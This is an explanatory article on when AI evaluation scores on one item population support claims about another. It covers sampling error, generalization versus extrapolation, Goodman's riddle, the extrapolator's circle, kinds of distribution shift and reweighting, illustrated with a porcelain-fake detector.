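# When Test Results on One Set of Items Support Claims About Another

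## Test items, item populations and the claims drawn from scores

People learn what an AI system can do largely by testing it. A tester gives the system a set of questions, images or tasks and reports the share it gets right as a score. The set is always limited, and readers of the score usually care about cases outside it, such as the questions customers will ask next month or the patients of another hospital. Psychologists and educational testers have long studied when a score supports conclusions about such cases, and researchers who evaluate AI now face the same problem.

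Suppose an AI system examines photographs of 100 "Yuan fakes", later objects passed off as porcelain from China's Yuan dynasty (1271–1368), and flags 86 of them as fake. A museum whose porcelain dates mostly from the next dynasty, the Ming (1368–1644), wants to know whether the system could screen its collection. The same question arises whenever someone tests a system on one kind of item and uses it on another.

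An *item* is one question, task, image or object on which a tester scores a system. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the network formerly known as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, uses "test item" in this sense and distinguishes it from a trial, which is a single attempt at an item. An *item population* is all the items that a stated rule of selection or generation would admit, and a test contains a sample of them. The *source population* is the one the tested items came from (Yuan fakes), and the *target population* is the one the claim is about (Ming fakes). A result *transfers* if it also holds on the target population within a stated margin. The user chooses the margin. A museum that needs to catch 80% of fakes can accept a fall from 86% to 82%, but one that needs to catch 85% can't.

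### Why a topic label does not define a population

An item population has to settle which objects get into the test, and the label "Chinese porcelain" does not do that. Even "Yuan fakes" is shorthand. The 100 pieces in a test might be those that an auction house withdrew from sale after laboratory dating contradicted the seller. That rule admits fakes good enough to reach an auction house and suspicious enough for someone to send to a laboratory. It leaves out market-stall souvenirs and forgeries that nobody has doubted. Another tester might buy 100 souvenirs and also label the test "Chinese porcelain", and the two tests might have no kind of fake in common.

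*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions many testers reuse for language models. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. The test is labelled "mathematics" but includes only problems with such numbers, and Bean and colleagues warn that a score on it would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

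For a narrow topic, a tester can write down an exact rule for which items belong. *On the Development of a Computer-Based Tool for Formative Student Assessment* uses additions that cross ten, such as 7 + 5 and 7 + 6, and anyone could list every such item. Nobody can make such a list for "writing an argumentative essay", and most abilities that interest AI evaluators are more like essay writing than like these additions.

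### Three claims from one score

Someone might conclude from a score of 86 out of 100 that the system catches 86% of these pieces, or that it would catch about 86% of further Yuan fakes that turn up under the same rule. The museum would like to conclude that it would catch about 86% of Ming fakes.

Test theorists have long distinguished claims about the tested items from claims about more items of the same kind. As *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* explains, classical test theory treats the items as fixed, so a repeat of the test would use the same ones. Generalizability theory treats them as a sample from a larger pool. For example, an examiner might keep 1,000 questions and draw 40 at random each year. A student's mark on this year's 40 can differ from the share of the 1,000 that the student could answer.

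In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report applies this distinction to AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of items that many testers share. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. Evaluators often publish one percentage without making clear which they mean.

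Benchmark accuracy is sometimes enough. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to know those specific questions. More often, the items represent other items, so the quantity of interest is generalized accuracy.

Neither of NIST's two accuracies covers the museum's claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) calls the step to new items from the same population *generalization* and the step to other benchmarks and populations *extrapolation*. Generalization needs a large enough random sample that is independent of the system under test. Extrapolation also needs evidence that performance stays stable when the population changes. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022) gives the example of question-answering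 systems that learned from Wikipedia passages but did poorly on Reddit posts and *New York Times* articles. It also notes that researchers mostly judge the similarity of two datasets by intuition, and lists a formal account of that similarity as an open problem.

### What a confidence interval covers

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around a score, calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples. A language model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, which Wang calls prediction noise. Because a benchmark's questions are fixed, this is the only noise that affects benchmark accuracy. The interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider because it must also account for the chance that the tester ended up with an easier or harder set of questions, which Wang calls data noise.

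Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here x is the model's average score on a question, σ² is the variance of its scores on repeated attempts at one question, and n is the number of questions. Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. With 100 questions and one attempt at each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 5 percentage points for generalized accuracy and about 4 for benchmark accuracy. As the model makes more attempts at each question, the error in benchmark accuracy shrinks towards zero, but the error in generalized accuracy cannot fall below about 3 points without more questions.

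Keller and colleagues compared benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy using real data from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). In the GPQA-Diamond results, which appear in NIST's summary of the report, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those pairs, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but this did not give good grounds to expect that it would do better on a new set. The report's preferred method, a generalized linear mixed model, treats each question's difficulty as a draw from a common distribution and estimates it along with the models' abilities. This method narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy but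 required extra assumptions about the data.

The study also shows that tasks with similar average scores can have different mixtures of the two kinds of noise. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. One task has word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their success varied more between questions. To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, a tester would gain relatively more from new questions on the table task and from repeated attempts on the logic task.

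All of this assumes that the tested items are a fair sample of the population. Miller says the population behind a benchmark is usually "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", and Freiesleben and Zezulka add that nobody can test the sampling assumption directly. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items. For most benchmarks, then, the interval estimates only how far off the score might be if the items had been a random sample.

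If the porcelain system always gives the same verdict on the same photograph, its accuracy on the benchmark's 100 fakes is exactly 86%, so it needs no interval. For its accuracy on further Yuan fakes, the usual textbook formula gives a 95% interval from 79% to 93%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are unreliable in small tests. With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements they recommend, runs from about 78% to 91% here.

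That calculation uses only the number of fakes, the number the system caught and the chosen level of confidence, so its result applies to Yuan porcelain and not to Ming. With 10,000 Yuan fakes and the same rate of success, the interval would shrink to between 85.3% and 86.7%, but the system might still catch 95% of Ming fakes, or 40%. The interval covers *sampling error*, the difference between a sample's score and its population's score that arises because the sample's items were chosen by chance. A gap between the Yuan and Ming scores comes from differences between the two populations, which researchers call distribution shift, and collecting more Yuan pieces can't reduce it.

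### Measures of detection

The 86% measures only how often the system catches fakes, because all 100 pieces were fake. A system that called every object fake would have scored 100%, so a tester also needs genuine pieces to judge a detector. Suppose the system works by giving each piece a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and that it wrongly flags 10 of 100 genuine Yuan pieces.

| Measure | Meaning | Porcelain example |
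|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of fakes that the system flags | 86 of 100 fakes, or 86% |
| Specificity | Share of genuine pieces that the system passes | 90 of 100 genuine pieces, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of genuine pieces that the system wrongly flags | 10 of 100 genuine pieces, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged pieces that are fake | 86 of 96 flagged pieces, or about 90% |
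| Decision threshold | Suspicion score at which the system starts to flag | Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 might catch 93 fakes but flag 25 genuine pieces |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | Halfway between 86% and 90%, or 88% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random fake gets a higher suspicion score than a random genuine piece, with ties counting half | At 0.93, the fake scores higher in about 93 of 100 such pairs |

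AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. A value of 1 means every fake scores above every genuine piece, and guessing would achieve 0.5.

The measure that matters depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In an example from NAAIMES, a company that uses AI to sort job applications may prefer high recall, to avoid missing strong candidates, or high precision, to keep weak ones out. A museum that can afford to send many pieces to a laboratory would favour high recall, also called sensitivity.

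A result can also transfer on one measure but not on another. Suppose the system gives every Ming piece, fake or genuine, a suspicion score 0.2 higher than it would give a comparable Yuan piece. The fakes still rank above the genuine pieces as often as before, so the AUROC is unchanged. But at the old threshold of 0.5 the system flags many more genuine pieces, and the museum sends them to its laboratory unnecessarily.

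### Why evaluators often cannot test the target

The museum should test the system on Ming fakes where it can, and it will then have little need to argue from results on Yuan pieces. But often nobody knows the right answers. The museum can score a verdict on a Ming piece only if it already knows whether the piece is genuine, and its own catalogue lists the most successful fakes in its collection as genuine.

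Known cases may also be rare or expensive to establish. If the museum could find only six proven Ming fakes and the system caught five, the Wilson interval would run from about 44% to 97%, which is too wide to base a decision on. Specialist tests of language models have the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 legal contracts that required law students and experienced attorneys to label, at an estimated cost of $2 million.

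Other targets are too dangerous to test directly. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers has to use practice systems or written questions instead of a working hospital. When a benchmark bears only indirectly on the evaluator's concern, NAAIMES advises drawing on use cases, threat models and expert knowledge to justify the connection.

Some target items do not exist yet when the test is run. Forgers will keep making Ming fakes after the test, perhaps using the system's verdicts to guide them. A company that tests a model before release has the same problem with questions its users have not yet thought to ask.

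## The argument from one item population to another, premise by premise

A museum that can't test the system on Ming fakes has to argue from the Yuan result. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. *Sampling:* the score of 86 out of 100 is a good estimate of the share of all Yuan fakes that the system would catch.
2. *Similarity:* Ming fakes differ from Yuan fakes only in ways that do not affect whether the system catches them.
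3. *Constancy:* the system, the test conditions and the measure of success stay the same when the museum uses the system.
4. *Conclusion:* the system would catch about 86% of Ming fakes.

The argument has the same form for any source and target. If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Even if a premise is false, the conclusion could be true by luck. For example, Ming fakes might be easier to catch in one respect and harder in another, and the two differences might cancel out. The museum could rely on this only if it knew the size of both differences. It also needs a parallel argument about the genuine pieces that the system would wrongly flag.

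### The premises in the porcelain case

The sampling premise would fail if the system had learned from the same photographs. Auction houses put their catalogues online, and a system trained on a page that announced a piece's withdrawal might reproduce the answer. The premise would also fail if the laboratory had misdated many of the pieces, or if the tester had picked the 100 clearest photographs.

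The constancy premise is easy to overlook because things can change while their names stay the same. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends writing down five facts about both the test and the intended use: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The Yuan test might have used the spring version of the software on studio photographs, with a threshold of 0.5, and counted every flagged fake as a success. The museum might run the autumn version on catalogue photographs from the 1980s, with a threshold of 0.3, and count a fake as caught only when its own laboratory agrees. People would describe both as "running the porcelain detector on Chinese porcelain", but none of the five entries would match. The museum can fix most of this by keeping the spring version and its threshold, taking new photographs and counting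 successes as the tester did.

It can't do the same for the similarity premise, because it has no control over how forgers made Ming fakes. Those fakes may differ from the Yuan ones in their shapes and painted scenes. That wouldn't affect a system that judges only the glaze, but it might ruin the performance of one that judges brushwork. Whether a difference matters therefore depends on what the system responds to, and nobody can tell that from a score of 86.

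### Goodman's riddle and rival descriptions of one result

The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose that every emerald examined before a certain time *t* is green. These observations seem to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined the word *grue* as follows. A thing examined before *t* is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is therefore both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" just as well. But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined after *t* will be blue.

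Reynolds points out that evaluators face the same choice, though they don't use words like "grue". If a model does well on a set of legal questions, evaluators could describe its success as general legal reasoning, as answering legal questions from supplied text, or as recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every scored item, but they lead to different predictions about how the model would handle a lawyer's request that requires a search for current law.

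Suppose all 100 Yuan fakes have blue decoration containing modern cobalt pigment, and none of the genuine Yuan pieces contain it. Then at least three descriptions of the system fit the test results equally well, if each allows for some mistakes. The system might detect fakes of any kind, fake porcelain, or modern cobalt pigment. The table shows what the system would usually do under each description.

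| Object | "Detects fakes" | "Detects fake porcelain" | "Detects modern cobalt pigment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan fake with modern cobalt | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Genuine Yuan piece | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ming fake with modern cobalt | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Plain white Ming fake | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Genuine Ming piece retouched with modern cobalt | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Fake bronze | Flag | Pass | Pass |

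"Detects fakes" and "detects fake porcelain" differ only over objects such as bronzes, so the museum doesn't need to choose between them. The pigment description matters much more. Suppose 40% of Ming fakes are plain white, and the system flags only 10% of these, the same rate at which it wrongly flags genuine pieces. Even if it still caught 86% of the other Ming fakes, it would catch only about 56% overall.

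More Yuan fakes would not help the museum choose between the three descriptions. If the selection rule admits only fakes with modern cobalt, another 10,000 would match all three, just as the first 100 did. To separate the descriptions, a tester needs fakes without the pigment or genuine objects with it, such as plain white fakes or genuine pieces with a modern repair to the blue. These objects don't have to be Ming. A genuine Yuan jar with a retouched patch would also be informative, but the original rule would have excluded it.

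Ruling out the pigment description would still leave others, such as "detects modern glaze". Goodman chose between rival descriptions by *entrenchment*, the record of a word's successful use in past predictions. He preferred "green" to "grue" because "green" has a long record and "grue" has none. Entrenchment gives the museum little help, because "can spot fakes" has a good record as a description of human experts, and image-recognition software may reach its verdicts quite differently. Other philosophers rely more on background theory and on knowledge of what causes what.

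Some inductions are much better supported than others, even though no set of observations rules out every rival description. We can therefore ask AI evaluators for better support without holding them to a standard that no science can meet. *Causal Disanalogy I*, a chapter of LaFollette and Shanks's (1996) book on animal experiments, gives a useful pair of cases. If concentrated sulphuric acid destroys a rat's tissue, we can expect it to destroy human tissue, mainly because chemists know what the acid does to organic compounds. We can't assume that years of exposure to low levels of the acid would affect rats and people alike, because that depends on how each body is organized. The porcelain case is closer to the low-exposure case, since the museum knows little about how the system reaches its verdicts. Extending the result to untested Yuan fakes is safer than extending it to Ming, because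 random sampling can support the first step but not the second.

### Projectibility

Reynolds uses Goodman's term *projectibility* for whether an inference from specified observations to specified unobserved cases has enough support for its intended use. Projectibility has to be judged for each inference rather than for a benchmark as a whole, because the same score may strongly support a claim about further questions of the same type and hardly support one about professional work. Reynolds aims to make evaluators state which description they are extending, so that others can check it, and doesn't offer a general theory of induction or a single test for choosing between descriptions.

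Reynolds lists four common sources of support. The first is direct sampling of the target, here by scoring the system on some Ming fakes. The second is deliberate variation, where a tester changes a feature that might matter and keeps everything else the same, for example by turning the blue decoration grey in photographs of Yuan fakes. The third is background knowledge, which gives reasons to take some differences seriously and dismiss others. A ceramics specialist might know, for instance, that forgers of both dynasties' porcelain buy pigment from the same suppliers. The fourth is replication at a new level. If the result held for Yuan fakes from a second group of workshops, the museum would have some reason to think that it did not depend on one group's methods. A hundred more fakes from the original workshops would not provide this. A bare statement that the two populations are similar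 is not evidence.

Evidence can support an extension, defeat it or leave it unresolved, and Reynolds advises against combining these outcomes into one overall score. To see why, suppose an Ontario law firm wants an AI system to draft research memos for its lawyers to review. The firm will accept the system for a type of request only if no reviewed memo cites a source that nobody can find and the data show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a substantive defect.

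For questions about whether a termination clause is enforceable, 1 of 200 reviewed memos has a defect. The upper bound is 2.35%, so the claim is supported. When the tester plants irrelevant cases among the search results, 2 of 200 memos have a defect and the upper bound rises to 3.11%, so that claim is unresolved. For questions about how much notice a dismissed employee should get, 18 of 200 memos have a defect. The lower bound is 5.9%, so that claim is defeated. If a firm had tested only the termination clause questions and assumed the result held for both types because both are "employment law", it would have approved a use that fails its own standard.

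### Validity and the conditions for each inference

Reynolds's account builds on a view of validity from educational testing. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, argued that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores and the uses they make of them, rather than of the test itself. On this *argument-based* view, a test user first sets out the steps from the score to the conclusion and the assumptions behind each step, then gathers evidence for and against those assumptions. Strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence for another, so a more precise Yuan score would not strengthen the similarity premise.

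Bolder claims therefore also need more evidence, even when they start from the same score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This accuracy is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which draw on some of the same techniques. It is much weaker evidence of human-expert-level reasoning, which includes common sense and adaptability as well as mathematics.

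Freiesleben and Zezulka turn Kane's approach into a procedure for benchmarks. The evaluator defines the intended inference, states the conditions under which it would be valid, collects evidence on each condition, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. Besides generalization and extrapolation, they describe *conceptualization*, the step from benchmark results to a task as people ordinarily understand it, such as "authenticating porcelain". The table lists their conditions alongside the museum's premises.

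| Inference | Conditions | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The items are independent of the system, come at random from one distribution and are numerous enough | Sampling |
| Extrapolation | Performance is stable across related problems and distributions, and scores on one measure are informative about other measures | Similarity, and the part of constancy that concerns the measure of success |
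| Conceptualization | The test problem captures the task, the data represent the task's classes and the measure reflects success at the task | Similarity, where the argument relies on a general ability |

The museum would need conceptualization if it reasoned that the system "is good at authenticating porcelain" and so must be good with Ming. It would then be using the ability to explain why the differences between Yuan and Ming don't matter, so it would have to show that the Yuan test covers what authentication involves and that catching fakes at a given threshold is a sensible measure of that ability.

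Even well-known benchmarks can use measures that fail in this respect. The ImageNet challenge, a photo-labelling contest, allowed a model five guesses per image. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a model could answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer and receive full marks. Their conditions also assume that the model stays the same, so they don't cover the risk that the museum runs a different version from the one tested. The museum has to rely on records such as Reynolds's five entries for that.

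The conditions are sufficient, but a weaker claim may need only weaker conditions. For example, evidence from image recognition gives more support for extrapolating models' rankings to new test sets than for extrapolating their scores.

In their second case study, this procedure narrows the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, which someone might infer from the results of the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds from years of survey data. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs.

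But the survey concentrated on poorer urban families, and adolescence is a volatile time. A later study of people in their forties reached 0.53 on the same scale for hourly wages, but found total income and employment status hard to predict. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore claim only that predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor overall, especially for young people from marginalized groups. "Life outcomes" is a topic label, like "Chinese porcelain", and it covers outcomes that differ in how well they can be predicted.

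### The extrapolator's circle

The evidence on wages came from a study of the new population, but the museum wants to extrapolate because it can't study Ming fakes directly. That requires performance to be stable between Yuan and Ming, and the obvious way to show this is to measure performance on both.

LaFollette and Shanks raised this difficulty about experiments on animals. Researchers who give a drug to rats to learn about humans need the two species to have no *causally relevant disanalogies*, meaning differences that would change the result. LaFollette and Shanks argue that researchers can't take this for granted, because evolution often produces the same function by different means. For example, two species may clear the same poison from the blood through different chemical reactions. Nobody knows whether a relevant difference exists, then, until the drug is tested on humans.

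The philosopher Daniel Steel named the problem the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, that researchers seem to need to study the target before they can justify extrapolating to it, but studying it seems to make the extrapolation unnecessary.

"Simple induction", as Steel calls it, is the assumption that results carry over unless someone has a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this assumption is easiest to justify for those who know the least, because people who know very little about two populations will also know of very few differences between them. By this rule, a museum that had never looked into how forgers work would have the strongest case for trusting the Yuan score.

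Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the mechanism in the population they can study, then compare it with the target population only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds. They caused cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which is a major cause of the disease. Researchers could not ethically feed aflatoxins to people to settle the question.

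Researchers instead compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second, only mice detoxified the poison very effectively. In rats' livers the resulting substance bound to DNA, and the affected cells had unusually many mutations of one type. The same type of mutation appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore a better guide to humans than the mouse, and researchers reached this conclusion without tracing every step from exposure to cancer in a living person.

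Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* why a partial comparison can be enough. Some late stages are bottlenecks that any effect of the poison must pass through to cause cancer. If the effect reaches the bottleneck in humans, no earlier difference between the species has blocked it, so the researcher doesn't have to examine the earlier stages one by one.

This method supports a weaker conclusion than the museum wants. According to *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), another review of Steel's book, the formal result shows only that the cause has a positive effect in the target if the mechanism works undisturbed in at least some of the target's members. It can establish that aflatoxin causes some human cancers without establishing how many. Similarly, the museum might learn that the system can catch some Ming fakes, but not whether it catches the 80% or 85% the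 museum requires.

Khosrowi adds that the aflatoxin researchers had an advantage because people had already been exposed and fallen ill, so the researchers were looking for the cause of an effect that doctors could observe. Policymakers usually want to predict an effect that hasn't happened yet. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know if they would work in a second. People in the second region might use the nets for fishing, but if nobody there had ever received one, the government couldn't learn this from local statistics. Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the process separately, for example by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net.

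The museum also has to predict something it hasn't observed, but it has an advantage over a toxicologist, who tests one organism, the rat, to learn about another, the human. If the constancy premise holds, the same system examines both the Yuan and the Ming pieces, and a tester can experiment on it as often as necessary. Suppose most of the suspicion scores collapse when the tester turns the blue decoration grey in photographs of Yuan fakes. The museum then has good reason to think that the system depends on the blue, and needs to find out whether Ming fakes have the same kind of blue. A specialist in forgers' materials may be able to answer that without anyone running the system on a Ming fake, which breaks the circle at this point. The evidence is still incomplete, because editing a photograph may disturb more than the colour, and the system might rely on something else when a piece has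 no blue at all.

Setting aside the Yuan score and testing the target directly may seem simpler. Reynolds calls this *replacement*, because direct evidence replaces the extrapolation. The Ontario firm can approve memos on termination clauses from its own sample without deciding whether the underlying model has a general ability in legal reasoning. Because the firm has only one system, it can't see whether higher benchmark scores go with fewer defects, so its results don't confirm the developer's benchmark.

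But replacement rarely removes the need to extrapolate. Even with hundreds of proven Ming fakes, the museum would still use this year's results to judge next year's acquisitions, so the tested Ming fakes would become a new source population and the three premises would apply again. The two populations would differ less, and the museum would have better grounds for believing that the remaining differences don't matter.

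A few target items can still be very useful if the museum chooses them to separate rival descriptions. Suppose it has six proven Ming fakes, all plain white. If the system detects only modern cobalt, and flags other objects 10% of the time, its chance of flagging at least five of the six is about 1 in 18,000. If it catches 86% of fakes of every kind, its chance of missing all six is about 1 in 130,000. These figures assume that the verdicts on the six pieces are independent, which might not be true if they all came from one workshop. If the assumption holds, testing the six white fakes could nearly rule out the pigment description, while testing 10,000 more Yuan fakes with modern cobalt could not.

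## How item populations differ and when a score can be corrected

The museum's similarity premise fails if Ming fakes differ from Yuan fakes in a way that affects how often the system catches them. Even then, if the museum knows how the two populations differ, it can sometimes use the Yuan score to calculate the score to expect on Ming pieces, or at least narrow it to a range.

Researchers classify these differences by which probabilities change between the source and the target. Here x is an item's features, such as the shape and glaze of a vase, and y is the right answer, fake or genuine. P(x) is how common the features are, and P(y ∣ x) is the chance of each answer for an item with those features. P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x ∣ y) is how common the features are among fakes or among genuine pieces. The subscripts s and t mark the source and the target.

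| Kind of shift | In notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Mix shift (covariate shift) | Pₛ(x) ≠ Pₜ(x), but P(y ∣ x) stays the same | The same kinds of item occur in different proportions |
| Prevalence shift (label shift) | Pₛ(y) ≠ Pₜ(y), but P(x ∣ y) stays the same | Fakes become rarer or more common, but fakes and genuine pieces look as they did before |
| Concept shift | Pₛ(y ∣ x) ≠ Pₜ(y ∣ x) | Pieces that look the same are more or less likely to be fake than before |
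| Coverage gap | Pₜ(x) > 0 for some x with Pₛ(x) = 0 | The target contains kinds of item that the source lacks |

A prevalence shift also changes P(y ∣ x), because a suspicious-looking piece is less likely to be fake in a collection with few fakes. This change follows from Bayes' rule, and researchers usually reserve the term "concept shift" for changes in P(y ∣ x) that don't.

### The four shifts in the porcelain case

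Suppose 80 of the 100 Yuan fakes are crude and 20 are skilled. The system catches 76 of the crude ones (95%) and 10 of the skilled ones (50%), which makes 86 in all. A specialist estimates that only 30% of Ming fakes are crude. If the system does as well as before on each kind, it will catch this share of Ming fakes:

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 50% = 63.5%

This is a mix shift. The system is no worse at either kind of fake, but the Ming population has more of the harder kind. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that users' prompts to deployed language models also shift significantly over time, between groups of users and across places. Its measures compare only the texts of the prompts, so they can detect a change in P(x) but not one in P(y ∣ x).

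A prevalence shift leaves sensitivity and specificity alone but changes precision, the share of flagged pieces that are fake:

Precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

With 86% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the system would flag 480 pieces in a collection of 500 fakes and 500 genuine pieces, and 430 of those (about 90%) would be fake. In a collection of 50 fakes and 950 genuine pieces, it would flag 138, of which only 43 (about 31%) would be fake. Accuracy would rise slightly, from 88% to 89.8%, so a museum that looked only at accuracy would not notice that most of the flagged pieces were genuine.

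This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025), which deals with medical markers that predict a later outcome, also considers two alternative assumptions. One is that the share of positive cases within each group, flagged and passed, stays the same. The museum can rule this out. In a Yuan test with 100 fakes and 100 genuine pieces, 14 of the 104 pieces that the system passed were fake, or about 13%, and the share among flagged pieces was higher. If both shares stayed the same, at least 13% of any collection would be fake, so the assumption can't hold for a collection in which only 5% of pieces are fake.

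The other alternative assumption, "proportional odds", is that the odds of a positive marker and of the outcome's unmeasured causes all change by the same factor. With the museum's figures, the paper's code would give a precision of about 48% instead of 31%. This assumption suits diseases, where a marker may be one of several causes, better than porcelain, where a flag doesn't cause a piece to be fake. Still, the choice of assumption can change the result considerably even when the data and the new prevalence are the same.

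For concept shift, suppose the system relies partly on the glaze. In the Yuan test, a well-made piece with a dull, aged-looking glaze was usually genuine. Forgers of Ming porcelain have learned to dull the glaze, so a piece with the same look is now often fake. The cue is no longer reliable, and the system catches only 20% of skilled Ming fakes. It therefore catches 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 20% = 42.5% of all Ming fakes. The earlier calculation still gives 63.5% because it uses the catch rates from the Yuan test, which don't reflect the change.

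As an example of a coverage gap, suppose 20% of Ming fakes are of a kind absent from the Yuan test, such as pieces from 3D-printed moulds, and the other 80% keep the mix of 30% crude and 70% skilled. At the original catch rates, the system catches 63.5% of the familiar kinds, which is 0.80 × 63.5% = 50.8% of all Ming fakes. It might catch none of the new kind or all of it, so its overall catch rate lies between 50.8% and 70.8%. That range is enough for a museum that needs to catch 80% of fakes to reject the system.

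### Reweighting

The calculation that gave 63.5% is an example of *reweighting*. Let k stand for a kind of item and r(k) for the system's success rate on that kind. The overall success rate R on the target is the average of the rates for each kind, weighted by how common the kinds are:

Rₜ = Σ Pₜ(k) × rₜ(k)

The museum doesn't know the target rates rₜ(k). If they equal the source rates rₛ(k), it can substitute those and then multiply and divide by Pₛ(k):

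Rₜ = Σ Pₜ(k) × rₛ(k) = Σ Pₛ(k) × [Pₜ(k) / Pₛ(k)] × rₛ(k)

With the last form, a tester can weight each source item separately. The weight, shown in square brackets, is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for a crude fake and 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 for a skilled one. The 76 crude fakes that the system caught then count as 28.5 and the 10 skilled ones as 35, which again makes 63.5 out of 100.

The derivation requires two conditions. First, the system must perform equally well on source and target items of the same kind, which is not true for the dulled glaze. Second, every kind of item in the target must also occur in the source, because otherwise calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The 3D-printed moulds violate this second condition.

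Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. The 20 skilled fakes now carry 70% of the weight, and the textbook 95% interval is about 48% to 79%, compared with 79% to 93% for the original score. With 50 fakes of each kind, the standard error would have been about 5 points instead of 8. A tester who expects the target to contain many skilled fakes should collect more of them from the source.

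The museum also needs a source for the target mix. It can't count the crude and skilled fakes among pieces it still believes to be genuine, so it might rely on police seizures or a specialist's judgement. Each 10-point error in the share of crude fakes would move the estimate by 4.5 points.

The museum also can't reweight a score if the tester published only the total. A system that caught 86% of crude fakes and 86% of skilled ones would also score 86% on the Yuan test, but its expected score on Ming fakes would be 86% rather than 63.5%. Reynolds points out that an average can hide differences that matter for a later claim, and recommends that testers report results in enough detail for the uses they expect.

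Medical statisticians have worked out the same correction for models that predict patients' outcomes. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, consider a health system that has data on patients' characteristics and outcomes in a source population, but only on characteristics in the target population it wants to serve. They call a characteristic a *prediction error modifier* if a model's error varies with it, as the porcelain system's error varies with workmanship. If a modifier is more common in one population than the other, the model's error in the source population is likely to be a poor estimate of its error in the target population, even when patients with the same characteristics have the same outcomes in both.

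Patients have too many characteristics for anyone to count how often each combination occurs, so Steingrimsson and colleagues pool the two samples and fit a model that predicts, from a patient's characteristics, which sample the patient came from. Each patient's weight is the odds that the patient came from the target sample. In a pool of 100 Yuan fakes and 100 Ming fakes, 80 of the crude fakes would be Yuan and 30 would be Ming, so the odds that a crude fake is Ming would be 30 to 80, or 0.375, as before.

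Their conditions match the two above. For any set of characteristics, outcomes must follow the same distribution in both populations, and every set found in the target must be possible in the source. The prediction model doesn't have to be correct, because the aim is to measure its error. But equal average outcomes for each set of characteristics are not enough, because if patients with the same characteristics have more varied outcomes in the target, the model's squared error will be larger there.

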